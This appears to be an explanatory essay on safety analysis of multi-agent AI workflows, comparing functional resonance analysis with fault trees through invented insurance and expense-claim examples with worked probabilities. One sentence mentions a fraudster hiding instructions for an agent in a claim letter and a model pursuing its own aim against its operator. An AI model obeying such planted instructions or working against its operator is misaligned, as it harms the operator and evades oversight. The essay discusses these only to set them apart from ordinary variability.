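# Failures from ordinary variability in multi-agent AI workflows: functional resonance analysis, fault trees and the evidence

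## Two explanations of accidents, and why agent workflows raise the question

In a multi-agent workflow, several AI agents pass work to one another, often together with people and ordinary software. Some failures are familiar from other systems: a tool crashes, an agent invents a fact, or a person approves something without looking. Safety research in aviation, nuclear power and medicine suggests a less familiar kind, in which small, normal and acceptable differences in how each step turns out may combine into an unacceptable result. The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) is a technique for studying such failures. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied it to an AI coding agent.

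### Agents that hand work to one another

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) run in a loop with tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, divides the loop into three steps. The model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through one of its tools, and observes the result, then starts again. A program that sends a document to a language model once and files the answer is not an agent, because it has no loop. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) makes the same distinction, describing an agent as adapting its decisions as it goes rather than following a set plan.

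Two agents form a multi-agent system when one can affect what the other does or knows, whether through a message or a file that both can edit. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Research uses a lead agent to split an open-ended question into searches, hand these to subagents that run in parallel, and combine what they find. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in several industries and found in mid-2026 that few organisations connected agents on purpose. Coding was the main exception, because coding products routinely start several worker agents under one coordinating agent.

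In an invented example, an insurer handles small household claims with two agents. The intake agent reads the customer's letter and photographs and writes a short summary. The assessment agent takes the summary, calls a search tool that returns the five most relevant clauses of the policy, and drafts a recommendation. A human reviewer approves or rejects the draft, and payment software sends the money.

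A customer writes that a pipe under the sink has leaked, that the kitchen floor needs replacing and, near the end of the letter, that the cupboard has smelled damp since spring. The agent's summary includes the leak, the floor and the repair quote but omits the smell, as its summaries often omit asides. The search tool ranks the clause on burst pipes first and the clause excluding gradual leaks sixth, so the exclusion never reaches the assessment agent, which recommends payment. The reviewer has forty claims in the queue and, as with most small claims, reads only the summary and the recommendation, so the insurer pays a claim that its policy excludes.

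### Looking for the part that failed

Most investigators would work backwards from the payment until they found something that broke or someone who erred. In *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (2018), Erik Hollnagel, the psychologist and safety researcher who created the method (FRAM), calls this "find-and-fix". He argues that it rests on a seldom-stated assumption, the "hypothesis of different causes", that things that go well and things that go wrong happen in different ways. Find-and-fix needs this assumption because, if both happened in the same way, removing the causes of bad outcomes would also disturb good ones.

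*An Application of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to Risk Assessment* (Hollnagel, 2013), a report for Sweden's nuclear regulator, recounts the history of this approach. Engineers developed fault trees, diagrams that trace an unwanted event back to combinations of basic failures, in 1961 to find out whether the Minuteman missile's launch control system could allow an unauthorised launch. In 1975 a study of American reactors made such trees, with probabilities attached, the standard way to assess a nuclear plant. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, analysts added human error to the trees, treating it much as they treated a stuck valve. After the Challenger and Chernobyl disasters of 1986, they tried to add the organisation too. Analysts kept adding to the list of things that could fail, but they still explained accidents as combinations of failures.

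That form also assumes that an analyst can understand a system by taking it apart, and that the parts are bimodal, meaning that each either works or does not. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) sets out both assumptions and rejects them for work that involves people.

Under the failure-based explanation, the insurer made this payment because the intake agent omitted a material fact, the search tool returned too few clauses, or the reviewer was careless. Each of these failures suggests a repair, and some of the repairs are good. For example, a compulsory field for the date when the damage began might have stopped this payment. But the explanation accounts less well for the hundreds of claims that the insurer settled correctly with the same agent, tool and reviewer working in just this way.

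### Looking at how work usually succeeds

Resilience engineering starts from those hundreds of claims. This school of safety research, which held its first symposium in Sweden in 2004, studies how systems cope with changing conditions and why work usually succeeds. Hollnagel and colleagues call the older outlook Safety-I. It aims for as few things as possible to go wrong, while Safety-II aims for as many as possible to go right. The difference changes what people study. If an activity fails once in 10,000 times, a Safety-I investigator examines the one failure, while a Safety-II investigator also studies the other 9,999 cases.

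Resilience engineers attribute what happened to people's adjustments. No instruction covers every situation, so staff fill gaps, take sensible short cuts and make up for missing time or information. This produces a difference between work-as-imagined, the process that managers and designers describe in documents, and work-as-done, the process that people carry out. In *Where the rubber meets the road*, Clay-Williams, Hounsgaard and Hollnagel (2015) found such differences in two draft guidelines that had looked ready for use, each for an intensive care unit. The Danish guideline, for transferring patients to an ordinary ward, relied on a short-notice meeting of a doctor and a nurse from both departments. When the clinicians modelled the process, they concluded that this meeting was unrealistic, although many later steps depended on it. The Australian guideline covered bed allocation, and staff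 could not have completed several of its activities by following it exactly as written.

Agent workflows have the same two descriptions. The prompts, role definitions and process diagrams describe the work as imagined. The trace, which records a run's messages, tool calls and results, describes much of the work as done, but it will not show that the reviewer skipped the letter.

It is unclear, even from the founding texts of Safety-II, how many accidents need its explanation. Hollnagel and colleagues write that bad outcomes come more often from combinations of known variability than from distinct failures. In their conclusion, they also write that most adverse events are relatively simple, or that organisations can safely treat them as simple, and that familiar methods can deal with them. They give no count to support either statement. They also write that the two outlooks complement each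 other and that Safety-II should not replace Safety-I, so even on their account people should keep looking for broken parts.

### Hollnagel's four principles

Hollnagel introduced FRAM in a 2004 book as the Functional Resonance Accident Model. *Framing the FRAM* (Patriarca, Di Gravio and colleagues, 2020) recounts that discussions among early users persuaded them that it was a method rather than a model, and that it suited complex work in general, not only accidents. It became the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, and Hollnagel published a book on it under that name in 2012. An analyst using FRAM describes a process as a set of functions, which are activities that produce an output, and asks how variation in one could affect the others. Four principles justify this approach.

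The equivalence of successes and failures is the principle that both come about in much the same way, which directly contradicts the hypothesis of different causes. Hollnagel quotes the physicist Ernst Mach, who wrote that "Knowledge and error flow from the same mental sources" and that only success tells them apart. In practice, investigators who follow the principle first find out how the activity normally goes well, and only then ask why it went badly this time. The intake agent's summaries are short enough to be useful because it routinely drops asides, but on one claim the aside mattered.

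According to the principle of approximate adjustments, people always have to adapt their work to conditions that nobody fully specified in advance. With limited time and information, they get these adjustments only roughly right. This rarely matters, because the adjustments tend to be close and colleagues know what to expect and compensate. A reviewer who reads only summaries on a busy day is making such an adjustment, since the queue would never clear otherwise.

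*The Four Basic Principles of the FRAM*, a short statement on the method's website, explains emergence by saying that the variability of normal performance is rarely large enough to cause an accident by itself "or even to constitute a malfunction", but the variability of several functions may combine to produce disproportionate consequences. Hollnagel contrasts emergent outcomes with resultant ones, which an analyst can explain from the properties of the components.

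This principle includes the modest claim that a bad outcome can occur even when every part meets its own standard. It also includes the bold claim that such an outcome is not causal in the ordinary sense and that nobody could predict it from knowledge of the parts. The insurer's payment supports only the modest claim, since anyone with the letter, the trace and an honest reviewer can follow it step by step. The bold claim is also awkward for a method of risk assessment. In the report for the Swedish regulator, Hollnagel writes that it is impossible to describe all the couplings (links by which the output of one function becomes something that another function needs) in a system that involves people, and impossible to anticipate more than the most regular events. If that is literally true, no method, including FRAM, could forecast most such accidents.

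The last principle, functional resonance, gives the method its name. A child's swing has a natural frequency, and small pushes at that frequency build up into a large movement. By analogy, the everyday variability of several functions may coincide and reinforce one another until the output of one function goes well outside its normal range. The variability may also cancel out, or a check may dampen it. Hollnagel prefers "functional" to "stochastic" resonance because the coincidences are not pure chance, since people behave and respond to one another with some regularity. The analogy is limited because the four principles don't provide a measurable frequency for an office or a hospital, or an equation for its behavior, as physics does for a swing.

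### Which variations count as ordinary

Comparing these explanations requires telling ordinary variability from failure, and they are easy to confuse after the event. Clay-Williams and colleagues point out that people judge the same kind of adjustment "correct" when the outcome is acceptable and an "error" when it is not. If the outcome decides the label, no evidence can count against either explanation, so a usable definition has to leave the outcome out. An output shows ordinary variability when it differs from others of its kind in content, precision or timing, but the people or checks that normally receive it would have accepted it if nothing had gone wrong later.

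One can test this by showing the output to someone who routinely judges such work, without telling them the outcome, or by looking for similar outputs that went through on other days without complaint. The standard will differ between workflows. Hollnagel notes that acceptable variability depends on the activity and the working conditions, and a delay that does not matter for a household claim could be fatal in an intensive care unit.

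By this test, the intake agent's summary was ordinary if the insurer's quality checks routinely pass summaries without asides. But if the agent's instructions require it to report every sign of when the damage began, the summary broke them, and the accident did involve a malfunction. The reviewer's case is harder. If the manual says to read every letter but everyone knows that nobody does, the reviewer's short cut counts as ordinary, because the definition goes by daily practice. A sceptic may reply that a sufficiently sloppy office would then never have any failures. This is a serious objection, and a reason to state both the written standard and the practised one whenever they differ.

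An example from Reid and colleagues falls on this border. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney, and the chatbot passes a booking agent a plain-text request that doesn't specify the departure city or travel class. The booking agent assumes, as is usually correct, that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and it buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Reid and colleagues class this as a communication failure and recommend a form that would halt the booking if fields were left empty. A resilience engineer could describe the same event as a chance combination of two habits that usually work, leaving details out of requests and filling gaps with likely assumptions. Both descriptions are true, and both support using the form.

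The definition excludes malfunctions, in which an output would have been unacceptable at the time if anyone had examined it. For example, an agent might cite a policy clause that does not exist. The next agent may then accept the error as valid input and pass it on, which Reid and colleagues call a cascading reliability failure. The final outcome can look much like resonance, but the cascade starts with an error.

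Attacks and deliberately misbehaving models need separate treatment because they can pass the acceptance test. A fraudster who hides instructions to the agent in a claim letter will try to make everything that follows look normal, and so would a model that pursued its own aim against its operator's wishes. In these cases a person or some goal-directed process selects the variation because of the harm it would do, whereas nobody selected the ordinary variability in the insurer's case.

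### Variation at machine speed

Hollnagel and colleagues wrote that technological components either function or fail, whereas human performance is "sometimes better and sometimes worse but never failing completely". LLM agents are technology, but their performance varies as human performance does. Much of their output differs slightly from one run to the next without being broken. Reid and colleagues list some of the ways agents vary, such as losing track of a task over long contexts, misstating their confidence, and responding differently to small changes in the wording of a prompt.

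Agents' variability is only partly like people's. Resilience engineering attributes variability mostly to adjustments that serve the work, so its advocates resist eliminating it. Some of an agent's variation is also useful adjustment, such as trying a second search after the first returns nothing useful. But when an agent's answer changes because someone rephrased a sentence, the agent has not adapted to anything. The first principle hardly applies to that kind of variation, and reducing it might do no harm.

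The matter is more pressing with agents than with a new group of clerks because agents work faster and can be copied. They act faster than people can intervene, and Reid and colleagues warn that checks designed for a human pace become saturated. Many agents can also run from one specification, so a flaw in it repeats across all of them. A harmless habit should repeat in the same way, whereas differences between people would tend to average out. If forty clerks summarise claims, some will mention the damp smell, but forty copies of one intake agent may all tend to leave it out. The insurer then makes the same wrong payment on every similar claim until someone notices.

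Agents may also displace the people who used to absorb such variation. Hollnagel and colleagues describe staff as a buffer that technology needs in order to work at all. A clerk who received a thin summary might have asked about it, but the assessment agent does so only if its designers arranged for it. Removing the clerk tightens the coupling between steps, meaning that there is less slack and one event spreads more quickly to the next. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that accidents are bound to occur in systems that combine tight coupling with complex interactions.

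However, many systems now in use leave little room for this problem. Reid and colleagues report that in tightly limited customer-service systems, often only one agent is active at a time, and it receives the whole original context rather than a summary. If the insurer had built its workflow this way, the mention of a damp smell would have reached the assessment agent.

Carlucci and colleagues nonetheless set fault trees aside when they chose methods for their coding-agent study. They argued that fault trees trace harm to the failure of individual parts, miss hazards that arise from interactions, and assume there is an identifiable triggering event. They did not test this argument by comparing their analysis with a fault tree of the same system. The argument also combines three questions that need separate answers: whether failures from ordinary variability occur in agent workflows and how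 often, whether an analyst using FRAM can find them in advance, and whether FRAM does so better than fault trees and other failure-based methods. Such failures might be common and FRAM might still miss them. Even if FRAM found them all, a fault tree might do the same with less work.

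## How functional resonance analysis works, step by step

*A brief Guide on how to use the FRAM* (Hollnagel, 2018) sets out four steps for a FRAM analysis: describe the functions, characterise their variability, look for possible resonance along the couplings, and decide how to monitor and manage it. *A Monte Carlo evolution of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM)* (Patriarca, Di Gravio and Costantino, 2017) begins with a "Step 0", in which the analyst decides whether to investigate a past event or assess what might happen. In a risk assessment, the analyst has to allow for the system responding differently each time, instead of working from records of one occasion as an investigator does.

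The purpose also determines what analysts ask. Analysts using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), another method for complex systems, look for control actions that could be unsafe, while those using FRAM ask whether normal variability could lead to a bad outcome "even if controls work as designed", as Carlucci and colleagues put it.

Suppose a company checks its employees' expense claims with three agents. An extraction agent reads the claim form and receipts and fills in a record. A policy agent compares the record with the company's expenses policy and writes notes on anything doubtful. A scoring agent turns the record and notes into a risk score from 0 to 100. Payment software pays every claim that scores below 50, and a person in the finance team reviews the rest. The company wants to know whether this workflow could pay claims that a person should have reviewed, even when all three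 agents are working normally.

### Functions and their six aspects

The analyst names each function with a verb in the infinitive, such as "to score the risk", without specifying who or what performs it, so the same function would stay in the model if a clerk replaced the scoring agent. Hollnagel recommends covering the whole activity with perhaps four to six main functions before detailing any of them. The analyst can start with any of them, because the rules for completing the model lead to the others.

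The analyst then describes each function by up to six aspects. The Input is what the function works on, or the signal that starts it, and the Output is the result. A Precondition must be true before the function can begin, but it does not start the function. ICAO's *FRAM* (2024), a guidance document from the UN civil aviation agency, uses the example of making coffee. The powder must be in the filter before anyone pours the water, but it does not start the pouring.

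A Resource is something the function uses while it runs. It may be used up, like blood plasma during surgery, or remain, like a mechanic's skill. A Control guides the function towards the desired result, and can be a procedure, a computer program or what colleagues expect. Time covers deadlines, durations and the order of activities. An analyst doesn't have to fill in all six aspects for every function, but a model with only Inputs and Outputs is an ordinary flow chart.

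For the three agents, the analyst might write:

| Aspect | To extract the claim's details | To compare the claim with the policy | To score the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Submitted claim and receipts | Claim record | Claim record and policy notes |
| Output | Claim record | Policy notes | Risk score |
| Precondition | Employee's identity confirmed | Current policy loaded | Check for duplicate claims passed |
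| Resource | Language model; image-reading tool | Language model; policy search tool | Language model; earlier decisions on similar claims |
| Control | Extraction prompt and list of fields | Policy prompt | Scoring guide |
| Time | Within an hour of submission | Before scoring starts | Before the nightly payment run |

Hollnagel requires each aspect of a function under study, apart from its Output, to be the Output of another function. Another function must also use each Output. In his example of making cup noodles, the function of waiting until the noodles are tender has a Time aspect of two to three minutes. Some function has to supply that figure, so he adds one for reading the instructions on the lid.

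The company's analyst checks the table against this rule and finds that several entries have no source. The analyst therefore adds functions for writing the prompts, maintaining the policy, supplying the language model and storing earlier decisions in the finance system. The functional resonance model now contains two links that a flow chart of the three agents would leave out. First, all three agents depend on one supplier's language model, so a change in it could affect them together. Second, some of the earlier decisions are payments that followed from the scoring agent's low scores, which makes a loop.

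### Deciding where to stop

The search for sources could go on forever because every new function has sources of its own. Analysts therefore distinguish foreground functions, whose variability could affect the outcome, from background functions, which they assume stay constant during the activity. A background function needs only an Output, or only an Input if it comes at the end of the activity. According to *A FRAM Glossary*, on the method's website, the analysis continues until it reaches functions that the analyst can assume to be stable.

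A stable function can still be wrong. A badly written prompt is stable until somebody edits it, and it can do harm every day. Whether a function belongs in the background or the foreground also depends on the period under study. The language model does not change while the agents process one claim, so the function of supplying it can stay in the background. Over three months the supplier may well replace the model, so the function belongs in the foreground. An analyst who left it in the background would exclude one of the likelier reasons for all three agents to drift in the same direction.

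Hollnagel suggests interviewing the people who do the work, preferably at their workplace. The questions should cover routine rather than mishaps, such as how they know they can begin, how time pressure affects the job, and which undesirable conditions they have had to get used to. The finance staff can answer such questions, but an agent's description of its own habits would be weaker evidence. For the agents, the analyst would do better to read the traces of uneventful runs and submit the same claim several times.

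### The model and its instantiations

A FRAM model contains all the couplings that could occur, and an instantiation is the subset that occurs under particular conditions. According to *Modelling Processes versus Modelling Functions*, a short note on the method's website, a FRAM model describes only how the functions could become organised, unlike an ordinary process model, which prescribes a sequence.

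Hirose's doctoral thesis at Kyoto University, *Envisioning Emergent Behaviors of Socio-Technical Systems Based on Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (2020), illustrates the difference with the example of starting a car. One model covers fastening the seat belt, pressing the foot brake, starting the engine, shifting into drive and releasing both brakes. In one instantiation, the driver sets off without fastening the belt. In another, the driver forgets to release the parking brake and the car does not move. In a third, the driver does not press the foot brake, so the engine never starts and the gear never shifts.

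The expense model likewise has several instantiations. When a claim scores 60, the finance team reviews it. When a claim scores 40, the payment software sends the money and the finance system stores the decision without that review.

Hollnagel tells analysts to look for resonance only within an instantiation, because they cannot determine the order of the functions without one. But he advises them to list the potential variability of the whole model first, so that one scenario does not narrow their view too early.

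The free FRAM Model Visualiser draws each function as a hexagon with one aspect at each corner and puts a red ring around any aspect that is filled in but not connected to another function. Hill and Slater (2024), in *Using a Metadata Approach to Extend the Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, describe an interpreter that steps through the model and can detect functions that would wait for one another forever. The expense agents could get stuck this way if the policy agent needed the expense type before it could start, and the extraction agent needed the policy notes to decide the type.

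### How outputs vary

In the second step, the analyst describes how the Output of each function could vary. Variation inside a function matters only if it reaches the Output. In the simple version of this step, which Hollnagel recommends trying first, the analyst describes whether the Output could come too early, on time, too late or not at all, and whether it could be precise, acceptable or imprecise. A longer version in the glossary has ten dimensions, including duration, magnitude and sequence.

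How precise an Output is depends on the function that receives it. A precise Output meets that function's needs, an acceptable one requires some adjustment, and an imprecise one requires interpretation or checking. The same policy notes could be acceptable to an experienced member of the finance team, who can phone the employee, but imprecise for the scoring agent, which cannot. An acceptable Output may still increase the next function's variability, because adjusting to it takes some effort or guesswork.

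An Output can vary because of the function's internal workings, the conditions around it, or what it receives from upstream. For a human reviewer, these causes might be tiredness, pressure to clear a queue, and a summary with too little detail. For the scoring agent, they might be randomness in the language model's choice of words, a shorter time limit on busy evenings, and a claim record that omits the number of dinner guests. Hollnagel considers upstream influence the main reason for variability, and functional resonance depends on it.

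Hollnagel also assumes by default that people vary often and widely, organisations vary slowly but widely, and technology is stable unless there is reason to believe otherwise. He allows for exceptions, noting that software can vary because nobody fully knows how it works inside. With LLM agents this exception covers most of the system, so the analyst has to measure or estimate how much each agent varies. In the expense example, agents perform all three main functions, so an analyst who assumed they were stable would find almost nothing to study.

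### Amplification and damping

In the third step, the analyst follows the Outputs along the couplings and asks at each one whether the receiving function would amplify or damp the variation. The answer depends partly on which aspect the Output supplies. Patriarca and colleagues give the example of an Output that serves as a Precondition. If it comes late, the next function loses time and the variation grows. If it comes on time, it may damp the variation, and if it comes too early, it may cause a false start. In ICAO's coffee example, a badly placed filter could spill the powder into the pot, but most people damp this variation by checking the filter again before they pour.

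Hollnagel suggests looking first at functions with many couplings. In one of his hospital models, the function of checking a patient's identity has five upstream couplings and three downstream ones, so variation can reach it and spread from it by many routes. He adds that this only indicates where resonance might occur, and that the analyst still has to work out how likely and how large the variation would be. In the expense workflow, scoring is the function to inspect first because it receives the work of both other agents as well as the earlier decisions, and its Output alone determines whether a person sees the claim.

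Hirose describes functional resonance as variability going past a threshold of acceptable performance. The expense workflow has an obvious threshold, the score of 50.

### Three small shifts in a risk score

For example, a claim for a restaurant dinner with clients might include a bill that seems to cover more people than the claim names. If every agent read the claim as a careful expert would, it would score 56, and a person would review it. The company accepts an agent's work if it moves the final score by at most 5 points in either direction. On this claim, each agent moves the score by −4, 0 or +4 with equal probability, so its work is always within the tolerance. A shift of −4 might mean that the extraction agent left out the number of diners, that the policy agent cited the general rule on client meals rather than the stricter one on guests, or that the scoring agent gave a tidy receipt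 slightly too much credit.

Three agents with three possible shifts each give 27 equally likely combinations, provided that the agents vary independently:

| Net shift | Combinations out of 27 | Final score | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 1 | 44 | Paid |
| −8 | 3 | 48 | Paid |
| −4 | 6 | 52 | A person looks |
| 0 or higher | 17 | 56 or higher | A person looks |

One low shift by itself leaves the score at 52, and the claim still reaches a person. Two low shifts without a high one bring the score to 48, and three low shifts bring it to 44. The chance of a wrong payment is therefore 4/27, or 14.8%, even though every agent stays within its tolerance.

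The chance of a wrong payment is higher if the agents vary together. They use the same language model, so a new version might treat informal receipts a little more generously at every stage, or a friendly covering note from the employee might influence all three. In the extreme case, all three always shift by the same amount, which is equally likely to be −4, 0 or +4. The claim then scores 44, 56 or 68, so the company wrongly pays one such claim in three. The average score is still 56, and each agent on its own varies exactly as it did before. A manager who checked only the averages, or only one agent at a time, could not tell a workflow that errs on 15% of these claims from one that errs on 33%.

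The loop through earlier decisions can make wrong payments more likely over time. Suppose each wrong payment becomes a precedent that lowers the score of similar claims by 2 points. After one wrong payment, a claim that deserves 56 starts from 54. One low shift takes it to 50, which still goes to a person, so the chance of a wrong payment stays at 4/27. After two, the claim starts from 52, and one low shift takes it to 48. All ten combinations with a net shift of −4 or lower now lead to payment, so the chance rises to 10/27, or 37.0%, if the shifts are independent.

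When the chance of a wrong payment is 4/27 per claim, the first two wrong payments take 13.5 similar claims on average. The chance then rises to 10/27, and the next two take only 5.4 more. After four wrong payments, the claim starts from 48, so the company pays it even when the shifts cancel out, and the chance is 17/27, or 63.0%. There is little warning, because the first wrong payment does not change the rate.

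Whether the variation is still ordinary at this stage is debatable. With two precedents and its own shift of −4, the scoring agent differs from the expert's reading by 8 points, which is outside the tolerance. But a checker who gave an expert the same precedents would expect a lower score and might pass the agent's work. The company would have to decide which comparison its tolerance applies to.

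The result depends on the couplings as well as the shifts. Suppose the scoring agent also sees the original receipts, which halves the effect of shifts in the other two agents' work. With independent shifts and no precedents, only one combination in 27 now leads to a wrong payment, or 3.7%. If the scoring agent instead gives the other agents' hints too much weight and doubles their effect, seven combinations in 27 do, or 25.9%, and a single low shift upstream can be enough. Halving the upstream effect does not help when the agents shift together, because three low shifts still add up to −2 − 2 − 4 = −8. The claim then scores 48, and the chance of a wrong payment is still one third.

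### Managing the variability

The last step is to decide which variability to damp, which to encourage and which to watch. The company could send every claim that scores 44 or more to a person, which would catch a claim that deserves 56 even at the lowest score it can get without precedents. But the finance team would also have to review a claim that deserves 44 in 17 of the 27 combinations instead of four, even though that claim doesn't need a review.

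Other measures may cost less. The company could allow only claims that a person has reviewed to become precedents, so that an unnoticed wrong payment no longer lowers later scores. Running one of the agents on a different supplier's language model could make the shifts less alike, though the two models may share tendencies. Hollnagel also wants analysts to enhance useful variability, which they tend to overlook when searching for failures. If the policy agent sometimes asks the employee for a list of guests when the bill looks large, the company could make that a regular practice.

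To monitor the workflow, the company could run a fixed set of claims through it each week and record each agent's shift on each claim. It should also track how often the agents shift in the same direction and how many payments made without a review become precedents, because it would see trouble in both measures before it saw losses.

### What a basic analysis delivers

The percentages above come from the assumed one-third chances, which no step of FRAM supplied. In a basic analysis, the analyst would have had only qualitative descriptions: the agents' Outputs are acceptable, the scoring function may amplify their variation, and all three share a language model. From these, the analyst could still have listed the dangerous combinations and the precedent loop as candidates for attention and suggested what to monitor, but could not have determined whether wrong payments would happen once in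 seven claims or once in 7,000.

Hollnagel writes that FRAM is "more qualitative than quantitative", mostly because there is no generally accepted way to express variability in numbers. Analysts also have to trace the couplings largely by hand. ICAO calls the method time-consuming even for proficient users, and better suited to systems already in operation than to those still being designed. A FRAM analysis done before the expense company's launch would therefore rest mostly on work-as-imagined, and the analyst should repeat it once there are traces of real claims.

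### The Monte Carlo version

Patriarca and colleagues replaced the words with scores and used Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn values. Their example was the runway incursion, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is wrongly on a runway's protected area. They described airport traffic control with 24 functions, from weather radar to issuing take-off clearances.

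Each Output gets a timing score of 1 (on time), 2 (too early), 3 (too late) or 4 (not at all). It also gets a precision score from 1 (precise) to 4 (wrong, a category added below imprecise). The scores are random because the same function does not perform identically every time. For timing, an Output that is normally on time scores 1 in 70% of runs, 2 in 15%, 3 in 10% and 4 in 5%.

The two scores are then weighted by what happens at the coupling. The analyst multiplies each by 2 if the coupling amplifies that kind of variation, by 0.5 if it damps it, and by 1 if it does neither. A last factor stands for the circumstances. Patriarca and colleagues considered the complexity of the airspace, the condition of the controllers, the state of the organisation, and disruption by outside events such as a blackout. They rated how severe each was in a given scenario and how strongly it affected each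 function, and took the average of the products, with a minimum of 1. The whole calculation for one coupling is:

coupling score = timing × precision × timing factor × precision factor × scenario factor

The scenario factor for communication between pilots and controllers rises from 1.125 in the mildest scenario to 2.625 in the worst, where the controllers' condition and outside disruption both have their greatest effect.

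Patriarca and colleagues ranked the couplings using a threshold of 24, the score of an Output that is too late (3) and only acceptable (2), at a coupling that amplifies the delay (2), in a moderately difficult scenario (2). They ran the simulation 1,000 times and called a coupling critical if its score exceeded 24 in more than 5% of the runs. A critical path, their numerical counterpart of functional resonance, is two or more critical couplings in a row that join at least three functions.

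The coupling between pilot–controller communication and the start of an aircraft's runway crossing exceeded the threshold in no runs of the mildest scenario, 27.5% of runs in the four intermediate scenarios and 77% of runs in the worst. Patriarca and colleagues therefore recommended monitoring everyday radio communication, for instance whether people use full call signs and whether all the traffic on one runway shares a frequency.

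Much of this rests on judgement, because three experts supplied the scores, the factors and the scenario weights. A percentage from the simulation is the share of runs in which an index passed a chosen limit, not the chance of a runway incursion. The multiplication also treats a late Output as exactly three times as variable as a punctual one, a ratio set by convention rather than measurement. Patriarca and colleagues call their version semi-quantitative, present it as support for an investigation, and suggest that real data could help validate it.

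The ranking could also miss the problem in the expense workflow. Suppose the analyst uses the published numbers, rates every agent's Output as normally on time and acceptable, assumes each coupling doubles the effect of imprecision, and sets the scenario factor to 1. A coupling can then exceed 24 only when the simulation draws the worst score for both timing and precision, since 4 × 4 × 2 is 32 but 4 × 3 × 2 is only 24. Each worst score has a 5% chance, so both occur in 0.25% of runs. No coupling is critical, although the workflow wrongly pays the dinner claim 14.8% of the time.

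This happens because the calculation scores each coupling separately and never adds the three shifts. For the same reason, the ranking is identical whether the agents vary independently or together. The company's experts could lower the threshold, which was set for airports. With a threshold of 6, about 32% of runs would exceed it and every coupling would be critical. The experts would then have found the dangerous path, but mainly because the threshold marks every coupling.

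### Equations in place of scores

Hirose also tried to make FRAM numerical, after arguing that its central terms, including variability, are too ambiguous to work with. He rates eleven working conditions, such as the available time and the quality of communication, and derives from them the probability that an action fails. If that probability doubles in one function, the ratings of the affected conditions in the next function fall by half. This makes it possible to calculate how variability spreads, but it measures ordinary variability as a probability of failure, the concept FRAM was meant to avoid. Hirose acknowledges that Hollnagel considers the older technique behind these ratings obsolete, but keeps it because it represents how people adjust to their circumstances.

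A more direct approach is to attach an equation to each function. Hill and Slater (2024) demonstrate this with an electric kettle in *How to Use the Metadata Facility in FRAM*. For a 1,000-watt kettle that heats one kilogram of water from 20°C for five minutes, the software calculates a temperature of 91.7°C and good tea. With two kilograms, the temperature is 55.85°C and the tea is weak. The analyst can also let the starting temperature vary at random and repeat the run many times. Hill and Slater report that a single instantiation originally could not handle feedback loops but now can, so an analyst could include the expense company's precedents.

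With these additions, an analyst can calculate a probability from a FRAM model. *An “Intelligent” FMV (FRAM Model Visualiser)* (Slater and Hill, 2025) presents a version of the software for this purpose. The probability is only as reliable as the equations and distributions used to calculate it. Physics provides the equation for the kettle, but no comparable equation exists for a reviewer's attention or an agent's reading of a receipt.

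The company can run the same claim through the agents hundreds of times, which it could hardly ask of its clerks, and replace the assumed one-third chances with measured frequencies. It would need to record all three agents' shifts on each run, because it could not work out from separate figures for each agent whether the chance of a wrong payment is closer to 15% or to 33%.

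## How fault trees treat the same workflow

To draw a fault tree for the expense workflow, an analyst starts with the outcome the company wants to avoid, called the top event, such as "the software pays a claim that a person should have reviewed". The analyst asks what could directly cause it, then what could cause each of those causes, and continues down to basic events, which don't need to be broken down further.

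Gates show how the events combine. *Fault Tree Analysis*, Ruijters and Stoelinga's survey of more than 150 papers, describes the common ones. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, while an OR gate needs at least one and a voting gate needs a set minimum number. For example, if a computer has three memory units and needs two to work, a two-of-three gate shows that its memory fails when at least two units fail. A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is just sufficient to cause the top event, so preventing any one of them would stop that combination from causing it. Analysts look first at the smallest cut sets, because the system is likely to be weakest there.

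If the basic events are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities at an AND gate. At an OR gate, the analyst multiplies the probabilities that each input does not occur and subtracts the product from 1. In an example from Ruijters and Stoelinga, three events with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1 meet at an AND gate, which gives 0.012. An OR gate then combines this result with another event that has a probability of 0.1, so the top event has a probability of 1 − 0.988 × 0.9 = 0.1108.

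A fault tree can include events in which nothing breaks. If a drawbridge opens because its keeper pressed the button too early, the bridge has worked properly, but an analyst may still enter the opening as a fault. The notation also has a symbol for events expected in normal operation. But each event in a standard tree either occurs or does not, so the analyst has to decide how much variation counts as an event.

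### The expense workflow as a tree

On the restaurant claim, each agent shifts the score by −4, 0 or +4 points, always within the company's tolerance. A conventional tree would have a basic event, "shift outside tolerance", for each of the three agents and join these events with an OR gate. Each basic event has a probability of 0, so the top event's calculated probability is also 0, although the company wrongly pays 14.8% of these claims.

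The result changes if the basic event is "low shift", with a probability of 1/3. Two low shifts are enough for a wrong payment, so the analyst uses a two-of-three gate:

3 × (1/3)² × (2/3) + (1/3)³ = 7/27, or 25.9%

This is above the true figure of 4/27 because the tree includes three combinations in which two agents shift low and the third shifts high. In these, the high shift cancels one of the low ones, so the claim scores 52 and a person reviews it. A standard tree cannot represent this cancellation because it is coherent, meaning that if a set of events causes the top event, adding another event never prevents it.

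An analyst could add a NOT gate, so that the top event requires at least two low shifts and no high one. That gives exactly 4/27, although Ruijters and Stoelinga warn that such a tree often indicates a modelling error. They also describe converting a fault tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which a table gives the probability of each event for every state of its causes. A component in the network can have more than two states, so each shift can be low, neutral or high, and the result is again 4/27.

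Analysts often add up the probabilities of the minimal cut sets, a shortcut that is reasonably accurate for rare failures but works badly here. The expense tree has three cut sets, one for each pair of agents, each with a probability of 1/9, so the shortcut gives 33.3%. Ordinary variations are common almost by definition, so an analyst who includes them should do the full calculation.

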